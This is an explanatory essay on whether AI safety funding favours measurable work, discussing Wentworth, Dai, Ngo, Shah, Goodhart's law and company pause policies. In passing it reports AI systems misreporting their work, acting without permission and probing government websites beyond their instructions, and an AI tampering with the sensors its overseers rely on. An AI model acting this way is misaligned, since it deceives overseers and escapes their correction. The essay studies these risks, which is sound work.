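# Legible metrics and the pull toward measurable AI safety work

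## What counts as measurable safety work, and what does not

AI safety is research, policy work and company practice aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Foundations, AI companies and governments fund it, choosing among projects that differ greatly in how soon and how clearly they show results. Critics within the field argue that this difference steers money and talent toward projects whose results can be expressed in numbers. Defenders of measurement reply that measuring results protects funders and researchers from fooling themselves.

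A funder might have enough money for only one of two teams. The first proposes to lower a language model's jailbreak rate, the share of attack prompts that get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. The team can run the same 500 attack prompts before and after its work, and report within months that the rate fell from, say, 12% to 3%. The second team proposes to advise a national regulator for three years by commenting on drafts, answering officials' questions and talking them out of bad ideas. If this goes well, a rule will be somewhat better than it would have been otherwise, but nobody will be able to show by how much, because nobody can see the rule the regulator would have written alone.

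An old joke often comes up in arguments about this choice. A drunk man loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. Social scientists speak of the streetlight effect when people search where searching is easy instead of where the thing is likely to be, and Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, accuses most AI safety researchers of it. *Looking under the lamppost* (The Universe of Disco, 2023) points out that the man is a fool only because he knows he lost the keys in the dark. Someone with no idea where he dropped them does well to start under the light, as long as he is prepared to move on later. A good part of the disagreement over measurable safety work is about whether anyone knows where the solutions are likely to be found.

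### Measurable and hard-to-score work

Measurable safety work produces results that a team can soon show as a number or a countable output, such as a paper or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models). Hard-to-score work has effects that no agreed number can show within a normal grant period.

Technical, institutional and epistemic safety work each include some work that is measurable and some that is not, so measurable work is not the same as technical work. Institutional work covers laws, public bodies, company governance, international agreements and advocacy. Epistemic work concerns how people and institutions form accurate beliefs and make sound decisions, and it includes strategy and philosophy.

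| | Measurable | Hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Lowering a model's jailbreak rate | Theory of what an agent is |
| Institutional | Counting bills passed that contain a group's wording | Advising a regulator for three years |
| Epistemic | Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known | Philosophy about which values an AI should serve |

Work in agent theory is technical but can lack a score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a well-known example, deals with reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. A competent reader can judge whether its arguments hold, but no test measures how much they lowered the chance of a disaster.

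Institutional work can be easy to count. In *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, Lewars describes a plan that his firm, which advises large donors, drew up with a climate advocacy group in 2025. The group listed the laws it wanted, so anyone can check the record to see which ones passed. It also put a probability on each: 20% that a bill on emissions intensity would pass the House of Representatives, 30% that it would pass the Senate, and 65% that some version of a permitting reform would pass.

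Lewars separates activities (writing briefs), outputs (the number of briefs) and outcomes (a law that changes), and complains that grantees keep reporting activities or outputs instead of outcomes. One grantee proudly told its donor about 20 policy recommendations but, when pressed, said that only 20% of them had taken effect, even in part. Outcomes can mislead too. The discussion under Lewars's post describes an organisation that placed someone in government and reported that this person wrote the memo to the National Security Council on an AI safety decision. About a week earlier, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

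Advising and advocacy are hard to score for reasons that better reporting cannot remove. An essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review compares two large, well-funded American campaigns that each lasted many years, one for health care reform and one for a cap on carbon emissions. Congress passed health reform in 2010, while the climate bill never reached the Senate floor, and the essay acknowledges that the difference may have been mostly luck. Even after a win, credit is hard to divide because many groups push for the same law and a campaign can seem hopeless for decades before it makes progress. Lewars grants most of this, calling the impact of policy work extremely difficult to evaluate. He claims only that a donor can track whether a project did what it set out to do. Such tracking helps the donor, but it measures only milestones, so the effect of the work remains as uncertain as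 before.

### Two meanings of "legible"

The word "legible" is central to much of the debate, and writers use it in two senses. In fundraising, it means easy for a funder to assess. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* advises charities to become "legibly excellent" to donors who work at AI companies, and Lewars uses the same sense when he writes that illegibility is a choice donors make by failing to ask the right questions.

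Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, uses "legible" in a different sense. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI, or allow its deployment, while the problem is unsolved. They would overlook an illegible problem because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Dai notes that legibility is a spectrum.

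A high jailbreak rate is easy to measure and easy to understand, which may be why people treat the two as the same. Any minister can also understand the loss of human control over AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. But human control has no agreed unit, and there is no instrument for measuring it.

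Small-scale adversarial robustness is the reverse case. Researchers make small changes to images, chosen to fool a classifier, and can measure its error rate to a decimal place. A survey of research areas co-written by Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, reported that no model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a very simple set of handwritten digits. The survey links this weakness to catastrophic risk, but a chief executive probably wouldn't delay a product because a classifier misreads an altered digit. The problem is therefore measurable but, in Dai's sense, illegible. Because "measurable" already covers what fundraisers mean by "legible", it is more useful to reserve "legible" for Dai's meaning.

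### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders in this field compare problems on three factors. Importance is how much good would come of solving the problem. Tractability is how much of it an extra unit of money or labour would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources it already receives. The framework began at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which together with the foundation Good Ventures has described itself as a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, turned it into arithmetic:

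good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The intermediate terms are designed to cancel, so that one quantity nobody can estimate is split into three that people can at least discuss. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a factor of ten, so users can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors.

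Suppose two problems are equally important. The first receives $100 million a year (6 points for neglectedness), and doubling the effort would solve 10% of it (6 points for tractability). The second receives $1 million (10 points), and doubling the effort would solve 0.1% of it (2 points). They tie at 12. If the estimate for the second problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, extra funding for it looks ten times as effective as extra funding for the first. A funder can roughly look up the spending figures, but tractability is a forecast, which is why 80,000 Hours calls it typically the hardest of the three factors to score. Fields without benchmarks have to ask funders to trust that forecast, because they lack even a record of changing scores to support it.

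Assessing neglectedness also takes judgement. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when others have ignored the problem for bad reasons, since sometimes they have looked into it and found nothing to do.

Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the three factors as stand-ins for cost-effectiveness. It says the organisation now puts somewhat less weight on tractability than in its early years, because problems that looked hopeless in year two sometimes became tractable by year five. Its example is the American movement for more housing, which won major reforms in New York and California after the organisation's early support. One success that a funder picks from its own record is weak evidence about the average hopeless-looking cause, but it shows that a low tractability score can be wrong.

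The survey that Hendrycks co-wrote applies the framework within AI safety and gives each area one to three dots per factor. Research on honest AI, meaning models that assert only what they hold to be true, gets three dots for importance, three for neglectedness and two for tractability. Automated moral philosophy, meaning AI systems that do original work in ethics, gets the same scores for importance and neglectedness but only one dot for tractability. The survey's entry for what researchers were doing in that area was "Nothing." The survey covers only problems open to experimental machine-learning research, so it doesn't rate agent theory or advice to regulators.

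The framework also doesn't settle the funder's choice between the jailbreak team and the advisers, because both work on the same cause. *Evaluation frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people over-apply the three factors, which suit broad causes, when they are mostly choosing between particular interventions. The funder therefore has to compare what each team can show, which favors the jailbreak team because of its graph.

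### Goodhart's law and the readers of the numbers

A jailbreak rate is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal people care about. Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people are rewarded for improving it. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height correlates only loosely with basketball ability, so the team ends up with tall players and misses better ones who are a little shorter.

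Goodhart's law is a tendency whose strength varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly at the extremes. If very large gaps are common enough, the highest scores tend to belong to cases where the measure is badly wrong, and pursuing those scores can harm the goal. The law alone therefore doesn't establish that a given safety score has become unreliable.

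How hard people push on a proxy depends on who reads it and what they use it to decide. Grantmakers use results to decide whether to renew a grant, but they often have little to go on. Lewars cites a survey by the think tank Future Matters in which 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything, including four of the six who worked at leading AI companies. The sample is small, but these donors have a close view of the technology. Hiring panels use publication lists to decide who gets to do research at all. Conference reviewers decide which papers appear, and a table of gains over earlier methods is easier to defend in a review than a new way of framing a problem. Governments use numbers to decide which models a rule covers and whether a company has complied.

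When company leaders decide whether to release a model, they read evaluations, which are structured tests of what it can do or tends to do. They have also recently debated whether a single number could be used to pace the whole industry. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss, often expressed as perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't capture what later training adds and companies could game it.

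Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much capability progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as frontier capability did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers built the open-weight models with no cap in force, so the estimate describes the gap between perplexity and capability before anyone had a reason to exploit it.

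People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to fund. Some, like Wentworth, think the field selects for easy problems and mistakes the resulting output for progress. Dai argues that solving the problems leaders already understand can raise risk, because it brings deployment forward while more obscure problems remain unsolved. Others argue for institutional and epistemic work on its own merits, whether or not it can be scored. Defenders of measurable work see visible progress as evidence that a problem can be solved with effort, and suspect that people doing unmeasured work often fool themselves. These groups disagree partly about what matters, but much of their disagreement is over questions of fact: whether rewarding measured results draws effort away from unmeasured work, where the money, people and papers in AI safety have gone, whether safety scores track safety,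 and whether AI research tools, which speed up some kinds of work more than others, will widen or close the gap between measured and unmeasured work.

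## The case that the field selects for easy problems

John Wentworth works on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He had hoped that alignment researchers would settle on shared methods and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he had basically given up that hope. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he argues that most of his colleagues have ended up working on problems because they are easy, and he tries to explain how this could happen in a field full of well-meaning people.

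### Alice and Bob

His main explanation is a story about two new researchers with computer science degrees and a few months of funding. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. Bob chooses debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can find the right answer. After a few months Alice understands much better why her problem is hard, but she correctly sees that she is making no progress and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues and his funders keep paying him.

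Differences in retention compound quickly. Suppose 100 people start on each kind of problem, and each year 80% of those on easy problems have enough results to continue, compared with 20% of those on hard ones. After two years, 64 people remain on easy problems and four on hard ones, regardless of which problems matter more.

Nobody in the story has to act in bad faith. Alice judges her position correctly, and a funder who drops her for lack of results reads her record correctly. Wentworth says that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones to work on. He believes they aren't, but he takes that as given. He refers readers to earlier posts and says that answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages. The model therefore explains how a field could neglect its bottlenecks, but the claim that alignment research has done so rests on arguments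 made elsewhere.

The selection argument also explains less about measurement than it seems to. Alice ends up in governance, where results are often harder to score than Bob's. This kind of selection moves people away from problems they can't make progress on, and some of them will go to other work that has no score.

Alice may have made no progress because none was possible, in which case her departure saved money. Wentworth replies that some people do make progress, most notably physicists, who know enough applied mathematics to spot an analogy and borrow a tool. He means people like those who attended ILIAD, a theory conference, and he thinks the field finds too few of them because it recruits through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. But his evidence is that these physicists see where to start and are making progress, and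 Bob would say the same of himself. One of ILIAD's organisers, though flattered by the praise, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and described work on debate, Bob's subject, as vitally important.

Other readers of the post questioned the example. One pointed out that the known theoretical objections don't prove either research line impossible, and that people often abandon a workable method at the first apparent obstacle. On that view, Alice left too early and Bob was right to stay. Another reader argued that few people work on the hard problems because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered the mathematical theory of agents, later more or less declared defeat, and many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. Anyone who stayed away for that reason was following expert opinion and was little influenced by funders' desire for visible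 results.

### The theory a company adopts

Wentworth treats AI companies as a special case of selection. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and who needs a safety strategy. Sam meets two clever safety thinkers, Eliezer and Paul. Eliezer's theory implies that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while Paul's can be stretched to make racing look acceptable. Sam adopts Paul's theory, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes. The first names match those of Sam Altman of OpenAI and the researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, but the story is an illustration, and Wentworth cites no record of how any company chose its safety strategy.

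Sam may want a pretext, or he may be sincere and bad at noticing his own rationalizations. Even a perfectly candid leader would probably produce the same result, because anyone Eliezer had convinced would be unlikely to keep running the company. It is therefore believable, even without documents, that AI companies end up holding convenient theories, though those theories may still be true.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, makes a harsher claim about the same history in *What just happened?* (2026). He argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade. In his view, what he calls "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading AGI companies push hard towards AGI in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research had lost most of its meaning. If Ngo is right, some researchers like Bob,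 who merely wastes his time in Wentworth's account, sped up the race to AGI.

### Carol's blank wall

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easier problems before any funder has judged them. His example is Carol, who also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases this would make problems undetectable, so researchers could no longer find a fault, fix it and test again. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. She can't see where to start, and within seconds she is thinking about something easier again.

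Carol may justify her choice afterwards by adding a simplifying assumption and declaring the problem impossible without it. She may say that the easier version is useful partial progress, or that it will help align near-term AI systems, which can then solve the harder version. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she doesn't ask whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning superintelligence, because the people around her treat it as useful.

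This is the weakest part of his case. He holds that someone who is avoiding a hard problem will always find another rationalization, so no answer Carol gives could count against his view. Two of her justifications are also strategies that capable people defend at length. Most research works by partial progress, and using AI systems to help align their successors is a plan, though it may not succeed. The closest this part of the post comes to an observation is a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You in a single attempt. Participants apparently kept adding an assumption, then insisting that the level was impossible without it. This is good evidence of a habit in puzzle-solving but much weaker evidence about why researchers choose their agendas.

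One commenter asked whether this flinching really happens, since people who raise new difficulties tend to earn respect for it. Another replied that it absolutely does, and recalled that five years earlier researchers would say more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they had to eat and have friends. But someone who says that has looked at the hard problem and made a career decision, so the recollection fits the story of Alice and Bob better than the story of Carol.

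Impressions of the field differ widely. A commenter who had met between 100 and 200 safety people in two years thought the vast majority were doing tractable, comfortable things. Another thought about 90% of the alignment researchers he knew were doing work that looked good for addressing the big problem, and named Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center as examples. He argued that if these agendas were doomed, Wentworth should be able to convince the able people pursuing them, and he was fairly sure Wentworth couldn't.

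A critic of the field replied that researchers seldom deny the flaw when someone explains it. Instead, they say their work is valuable anyway, perhaps as one piece of a larger solution. The critic reasonably answered that it is hard to make work fit a solution whose details nobody knows, and that few people have tried. Still, researchers would hold on to their agenda whether they were rationalizing or right, so a failure to persuade them is little evidence either way. Critics may not have tried very hard, either. One reader who had watched these exchanges complained that critics keep repeating the same high-level objection without working through the papers, although researchers are often willing to discuss how their work might fail and even to change direction.

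### Ngo on the marginalist mindset

Even if most researchers choose easier problems, their results might add up, but Ngo doubted this in a December 2025 comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In that post, a Google DeepMind team explained why it had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Ngo wrote that a generation of researchers had ended up with a "very marginalist mindset". His examples included Beth Barnes's evaluations, Daniel Kokotajlo's scenarios about the future of AI, Open Philanthropy's forecasting, frightening demonstrations, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and policy approaches like SB-1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

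Ngo's complaint extends beyond researchers' fondness for benchmarks, since much of that list is institutional or epistemic work. He thinks most of the field is "Goodharting" on the subgoal of writing a persuasive memo to send to politicians. A memo can be a proxy just as a jailbreak rate can, and a field that becomes good at persuading officials may still have no way to make a dangerous model safe.

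Kokotajlo was surprised to be on Ngo's list. He described his work as forecasting, to which the label "marginalist" doesn't apply, and as making plans that would solve approximately all the problems. Ngo came to regret the word, but he still counted political work as ambitious only if it tried to change the political system itself, rather than just get the system to do something. He also said he had combined two complaints. The first was about the work on his list, all of which has mainly political benefits and doesn't try to make models more aligned. Separately, he was sceptical of people who do try to align models but approach the problem as engineers. He wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a solution would work.

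Rohin Shah, who also works on safety at Google DeepMind, objected that many people simply believe modest approaches can reduce risk substantially, and said that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He named several methods that could prevent a catastrophe, including reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, though it might be impossible to confirm beforehand that they would. Another participant expected such methods to reduce risk greatly but didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment. This person thought a search for a new paradigm might achieve more or might waste a lot of time.

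The history of AI gives Shah some support. A commenter on Wentworth's post recalled that many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching unrelated to real understanding. Most papers in the field were useless, the important early results on scaling attracted little notice, and AI still advanced at an alarming pace. Ngo describes the same history as a loss, because researchers turning to deep learning paused their attempt to understand cognition in order to optimize more legible metrics. Both accounts can be true. Optimizing metrics produced very capable systems that nobody understood, and researchers could build them without that understanding because they could see when a model wrote nonsense. A model's output doesn't reveal sensor tampering in the same way, so this history is least reassuring about the problem that stopped Carol.

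Shah also thought Ngo's views sat oddly together, because Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% and yet expects little from engineering. Shah's reasoning uses a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the chance of success climbs slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near certainty:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Here x stands for how favourable the overall situation is. A modest improvement that raises x by 0.2 would increase a 50% chance of success to 55%, but a 2% chance to only 2.4%. Ten such improvements would raise those chances to about 88% and 13%. Someone who thinks success and failure are about equally likely should therefore value modest steps highly, while someone who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed has more reason to gamble on a breakthrough.

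The argument assumes that the steps go in the right direction, and Ngo disputes this. He thinks approximately the only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good are the theory of agents and mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks work inside). He is unsure whether evaluations and nearly all governance work help, do harm or have no net effect. Shah listed being unable to tell improvements from mistakes among the few situations in which engineering would fail, but considered it an unusual view. He accepted that almost any part of the safety community has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, and still expected a large benefit overall. Both agree that modest steps can add up in principle, but they differ on how often people can tell a good step from a bad one.

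Ngo's complaint also covers people who choose modest work deliberately, a case that the story of Alice and Bob leaves out. He quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who spends most of his time on interventions that AI companies could adopt on a low budget. Shlegeris chose these modest steps because he expects companies to spend little. A person can think his strategy is mistaken without assuming that it came from funding pressure or a mental flinch.

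### Telling ease from promise

At any one moment, a field that selects for easy problems looks much like one that selects for promising problems, since both contain many people working where they get results. The difference should show when a line of work keeps producing results but stops looking important, because only people who chose it for its promise would leave. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a DeepMind team that did leave. In 2024 the team was improving the standard scores for sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into readable concepts, and it later concluded that it had learned little from those scores. But this is one team with a large company behind it, and Bob, who has to renew a grant every few months, would find it much harder to leave.

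A funder could run a better test by asking whether early output predicts later usefulness. Before any work begins, reviewers who include critics like Wentworth would rate each project's importance. The funder would record what each project had produced after six months, then check several years later which findings still held for much newer models. Wentworth proposes a similar standard, that work should remain relevant after the rest of the problem has changed in ways nobody predicted. If, among projects rated equally important, those with more to show at six months also produce findings that hold up better, then Bob's toy results were a sign of promise and his funders were right to keep paying. If early output predicts only further output, his funders were rewarding him for choosing an easy problem.

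Such a test would reveal little about Alice, because she is no longer there to follow up. To learn whether her problem was hopeless, a funder would have to pay people like her for perhaps five years without visible results. Steady progress by even a few of them would show that ordinary grants had been cutting off good work. Failure would be harder to interpret, because Wentworth could reply that the funder had picked the wrong people. He may already be losing some of the right ones. A physics doctoral student who read his post wanted to help, but the student's only lead was MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, which seemed likely to lead to streetlight research.

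## The case that solving well-understood problems can raise risk

While Wentworth thinks researchers who choose easy problems mostly waste their time, Wei Dai argues that their successes can do harm. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, posted in November 2025, Dai assumes that company leaders and policymakers hold back an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it. On this view, solving that problem removes their reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner. Researchers then have less time to solve the problems that leaders can't see, which weren't delaying deployment.

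Dai therefore thinks work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He compares it to research that makes AI more capable, because both lead companies to deploy very powerful systems sooner. His examples of legible problems include a model that says it wants to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists build biological weapons on request. He thinks the most legible problem for Elon Musk's company xAI is probably wokeness.

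The idea came to Dai after he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. He had often said that he wanted more philosophers in the field, so he was puzzled that the news made him feel bad. He decided that he really wanted philosophers to work on problems that leaders overlook, and first to make leaders aware of them. Researchers are unlikely to solve an obscure problem, and a company that doesn't know about the problem is unlikely to use their solution. If leaders understood the problem, they would wait. Dai concludes that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it.

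### Problems leaders overlook

When readers asked for examples, Dai listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025). One is that human morality often results from status games that amplify random parts of what people value, so an AI that faithfully served it could produce frightening results. Another is that AI could corrupt people by giving them power over space colonies or vast virtual worlds. A third is that AI systems could manipulate people, even unintentionally.

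Dai also worries that AI could go wrong in many separate ways, which would make short pauses surprisingly unhelpful compared with long ones. If there were five independent unsolved problems, each with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 3%. Solving one problem would raise it only to about 6%, while solving the last of the five would raise it from 50% to 100%. In this example, a pause long enough to solve only one problem achieves little, and the extra time to work on the rest is very valuable.

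None of these problems has an agreed score, and Dai expects researchers and funders to neglect problems that leaders can't see. But researchers and funders may have good reasons for neglecting some of them. One reader suggested that legibility might track importance fairly well, in which case Dai's advice would move scarce talent from urgent problems to "fruitless navel-gazing". The same reader thought most of the philosophical questions could wait until people had built a very capable AI, provided that it accepted correction. But someone would still have to decide when and how to correct it, and power could corrupt that person.

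Dai has no hope of making every problem on his list legible to decision-makers. He has some hope that future AI advisers will understand these problems, but that depends on AI becoming good at philosophy, which he considers another neglected problem. He also suggests telling decision-makers that important problems they can't see probably exist, so that they don't treat progress on the visible ones as permission to go ahead. Leaders could accept this without understanding the philosophy, but they would then need some other way to decide when to stop waiting.

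### A worked example

Suppose researchers will solve an illegible problem in year 9 and a legible problem in year 10. With extra staff, they could solve the legible problem in year 7. Whether the extra staff make the world safer depends on how developers decide when to deploy.

| | Deployment | Legible problem | Illegible problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers wait for the legible problem, no extra staff | Year 10 | Solved | Solved |
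| Developers wait for the legible problem, extra staff | Year 7 | Solved | Unsolved |
| Developers deploy in year 8 regardless, no extra staff | Year 8 | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| Developers deploy in year 8 regardless, extra staff | Year 8 | Solved | Unsolved |

If developers wait to deploy until the legible problem is solved, the extra staff do harm, because they bring deployment forward to when the illegible problem is still unsolved. If developers deploy in year 8 regardless, the extra staff reduce the number of unsolved problems at deployment from two to one.

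A funder who doesn't know which will happen can put a probability p on developers waiting. Let L be the harm from deploying with the legible problem unsolved and I the harm from deploying with the illegible one unsolved, and suppose that the two harms simply add up. Hiring the extra staff then reduces expected harm if

(1 − p) × L > p × I

If both problems are equally harmful, the funder should hire as long as the chance of waiting is below 50%. If the illegible problem is four times as harmful, the chance has to be below 20%.

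Dai's preferred strategy depends on the same assumption. Suppose someone convinces developers in year 6 that the illegible problem is real. Developers who wait for solutions to the problems they recognize will now wait for both, so the extra staff bring deployment forward only to year 9, when both problems are solved. Developers who deploy in year 8 regardless will do so knowing that the illegible problem is unsolved. Persuading them helps only if it also attracts researchers who can solve the problem a year early.

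### Do developers wait?

Several of Dai's readers doubted this argument. One said alignment problems were already plainly unsolved, yet nobody powerful was moving to halt AI development. Another expected competition to push a company into deploying a system even if someone clearly showed its leaders a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler, so at least one government customer overlooked a very visible failure. But an offensive chatbot is far from a catastrophe, so the contract is weak evidence of what leaders would do if they saw one coming.

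Dai replied that his argument could be restated to cover only safety problems that are likely to delay deployment. The reasoning then holds, but it applies only to problems that companies will actually wait to solve, and there could be very few of those.

Anthropic made the best-known promise to wait. In September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if its models became dangerously capable before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's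 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors weren't meeting similar standards, and they had already thought a pause unlikely. They also note that Anthropic acknowledged having a reason not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. This complicates Dai's argument, which treats what leaders can see as a fact about the problem, because a company that has to stop when it sees a problem has a reason not to look very hard.

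Still, known risks did affect Anthropic's releases. The policy required safeguards before models could launch, and Anthropic (2026) credits it with pushing the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which remain in place. The company had less success persuading others. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Anthropic says this uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments. The danger of biological weapons is easy to understand, yet more than two years of testing didn't produce a case strong enough to make others act. Persuading leaders to delay a product because of status games in human morality is much harder.

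OpenAI's record in 2026 gives Dai's argument more support. The company halted development of its models in July, after a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI announced it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra, and would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also put its largest planned run on hold. But by 11 September, five weeks after the announcement, OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra.

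Two weeks later OpenAI paused training again, because its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It then scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Zeff called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. OpenAI published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, the month after GPT-6.1 was due.

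So at least one leading company sometimes holds back a model because of a known problem. The short delays could mean that OpenAI will tolerate only a few weeks of waiting. Or OpenAI may have waited as long as it had to, and its staff fixed enough of the problem quickly. If so, their work brought the releases forward, much as Dai describes. None of these cases forced OpenAI to choose between releasing a model and waiting years for a solution.

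Dai's argument is much weaker if developers will delay deployment by a few weeks at most. Suppose the developers in the example plan to deploy in year 8 and will wait at most two more months for a solution to the legible problem. Adding staff to that problem would then give researchers two months less to work on the illegible problem, which they wouldn't have solved in that time anyway. It would also prevent a deployment with both problems unsolved.

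Longer waits probably depend on what rivals and governments do. OpenAI's Sam Altman has discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with other companies, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult to reach. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

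Dai's argument has stronger support on which problems can delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy models above certain capability thresholds until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tracked capabilities as biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 over deception and unauthorized actions, which it can also test for. Nothing in this record suggests that a company would delay a model because AI might give someone corrupting power over a space colony.

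### Prerequisites and partial understanding

Even if developers do wait, solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving an illegible one. Dai attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, who used it to defend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. As Dai restates the argument, aligning current models builds the knowledge and skills researchers will need to align much more capable ones. Dai questions how strong that dependency is and asks whether some even less legible problems would be safer and more valuable to work on.

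Suppose that in the worked example, solving the illegible problem depends on solving the legible one first and takes two more years. Extra staff then move the two solutions from years 10 and 12 to years 7 and 9. Developers who wait only for the legible problem to be solved will deploy two years too early with or without the extra staff. If developers instead plan to deploy in year 10 for some other reason, both problems will be solved by then with the extra staff, but the illegible one will still be unsolved without them. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when something other than safety research sets the deployment date.

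Other readers objected to the sharp line between legible and illegible problems, which Dai had admitted was a simplification. Leaders may half understand a problem, and work on it can help them understand the rest. Even failed work can do this. One reader noted that if defences against jailbreaks keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy. Measurable work of this kind makes a problem more legible without bringing deployment forward.

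Legibility also depends on the audience. One reader saw much of Dai's argument in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who looks for problems that AI companies aren't yet working on. This reader thinks many researchers who work on current models agree with Dai that they should tackle problems executives overlook, and believe their own problems qualify. These researchers also expect executives to notice more problems as AI becomes more capable, so they want to have solutions ready by then. Dai is less confident that anyone will notice the philosophical problems in time.

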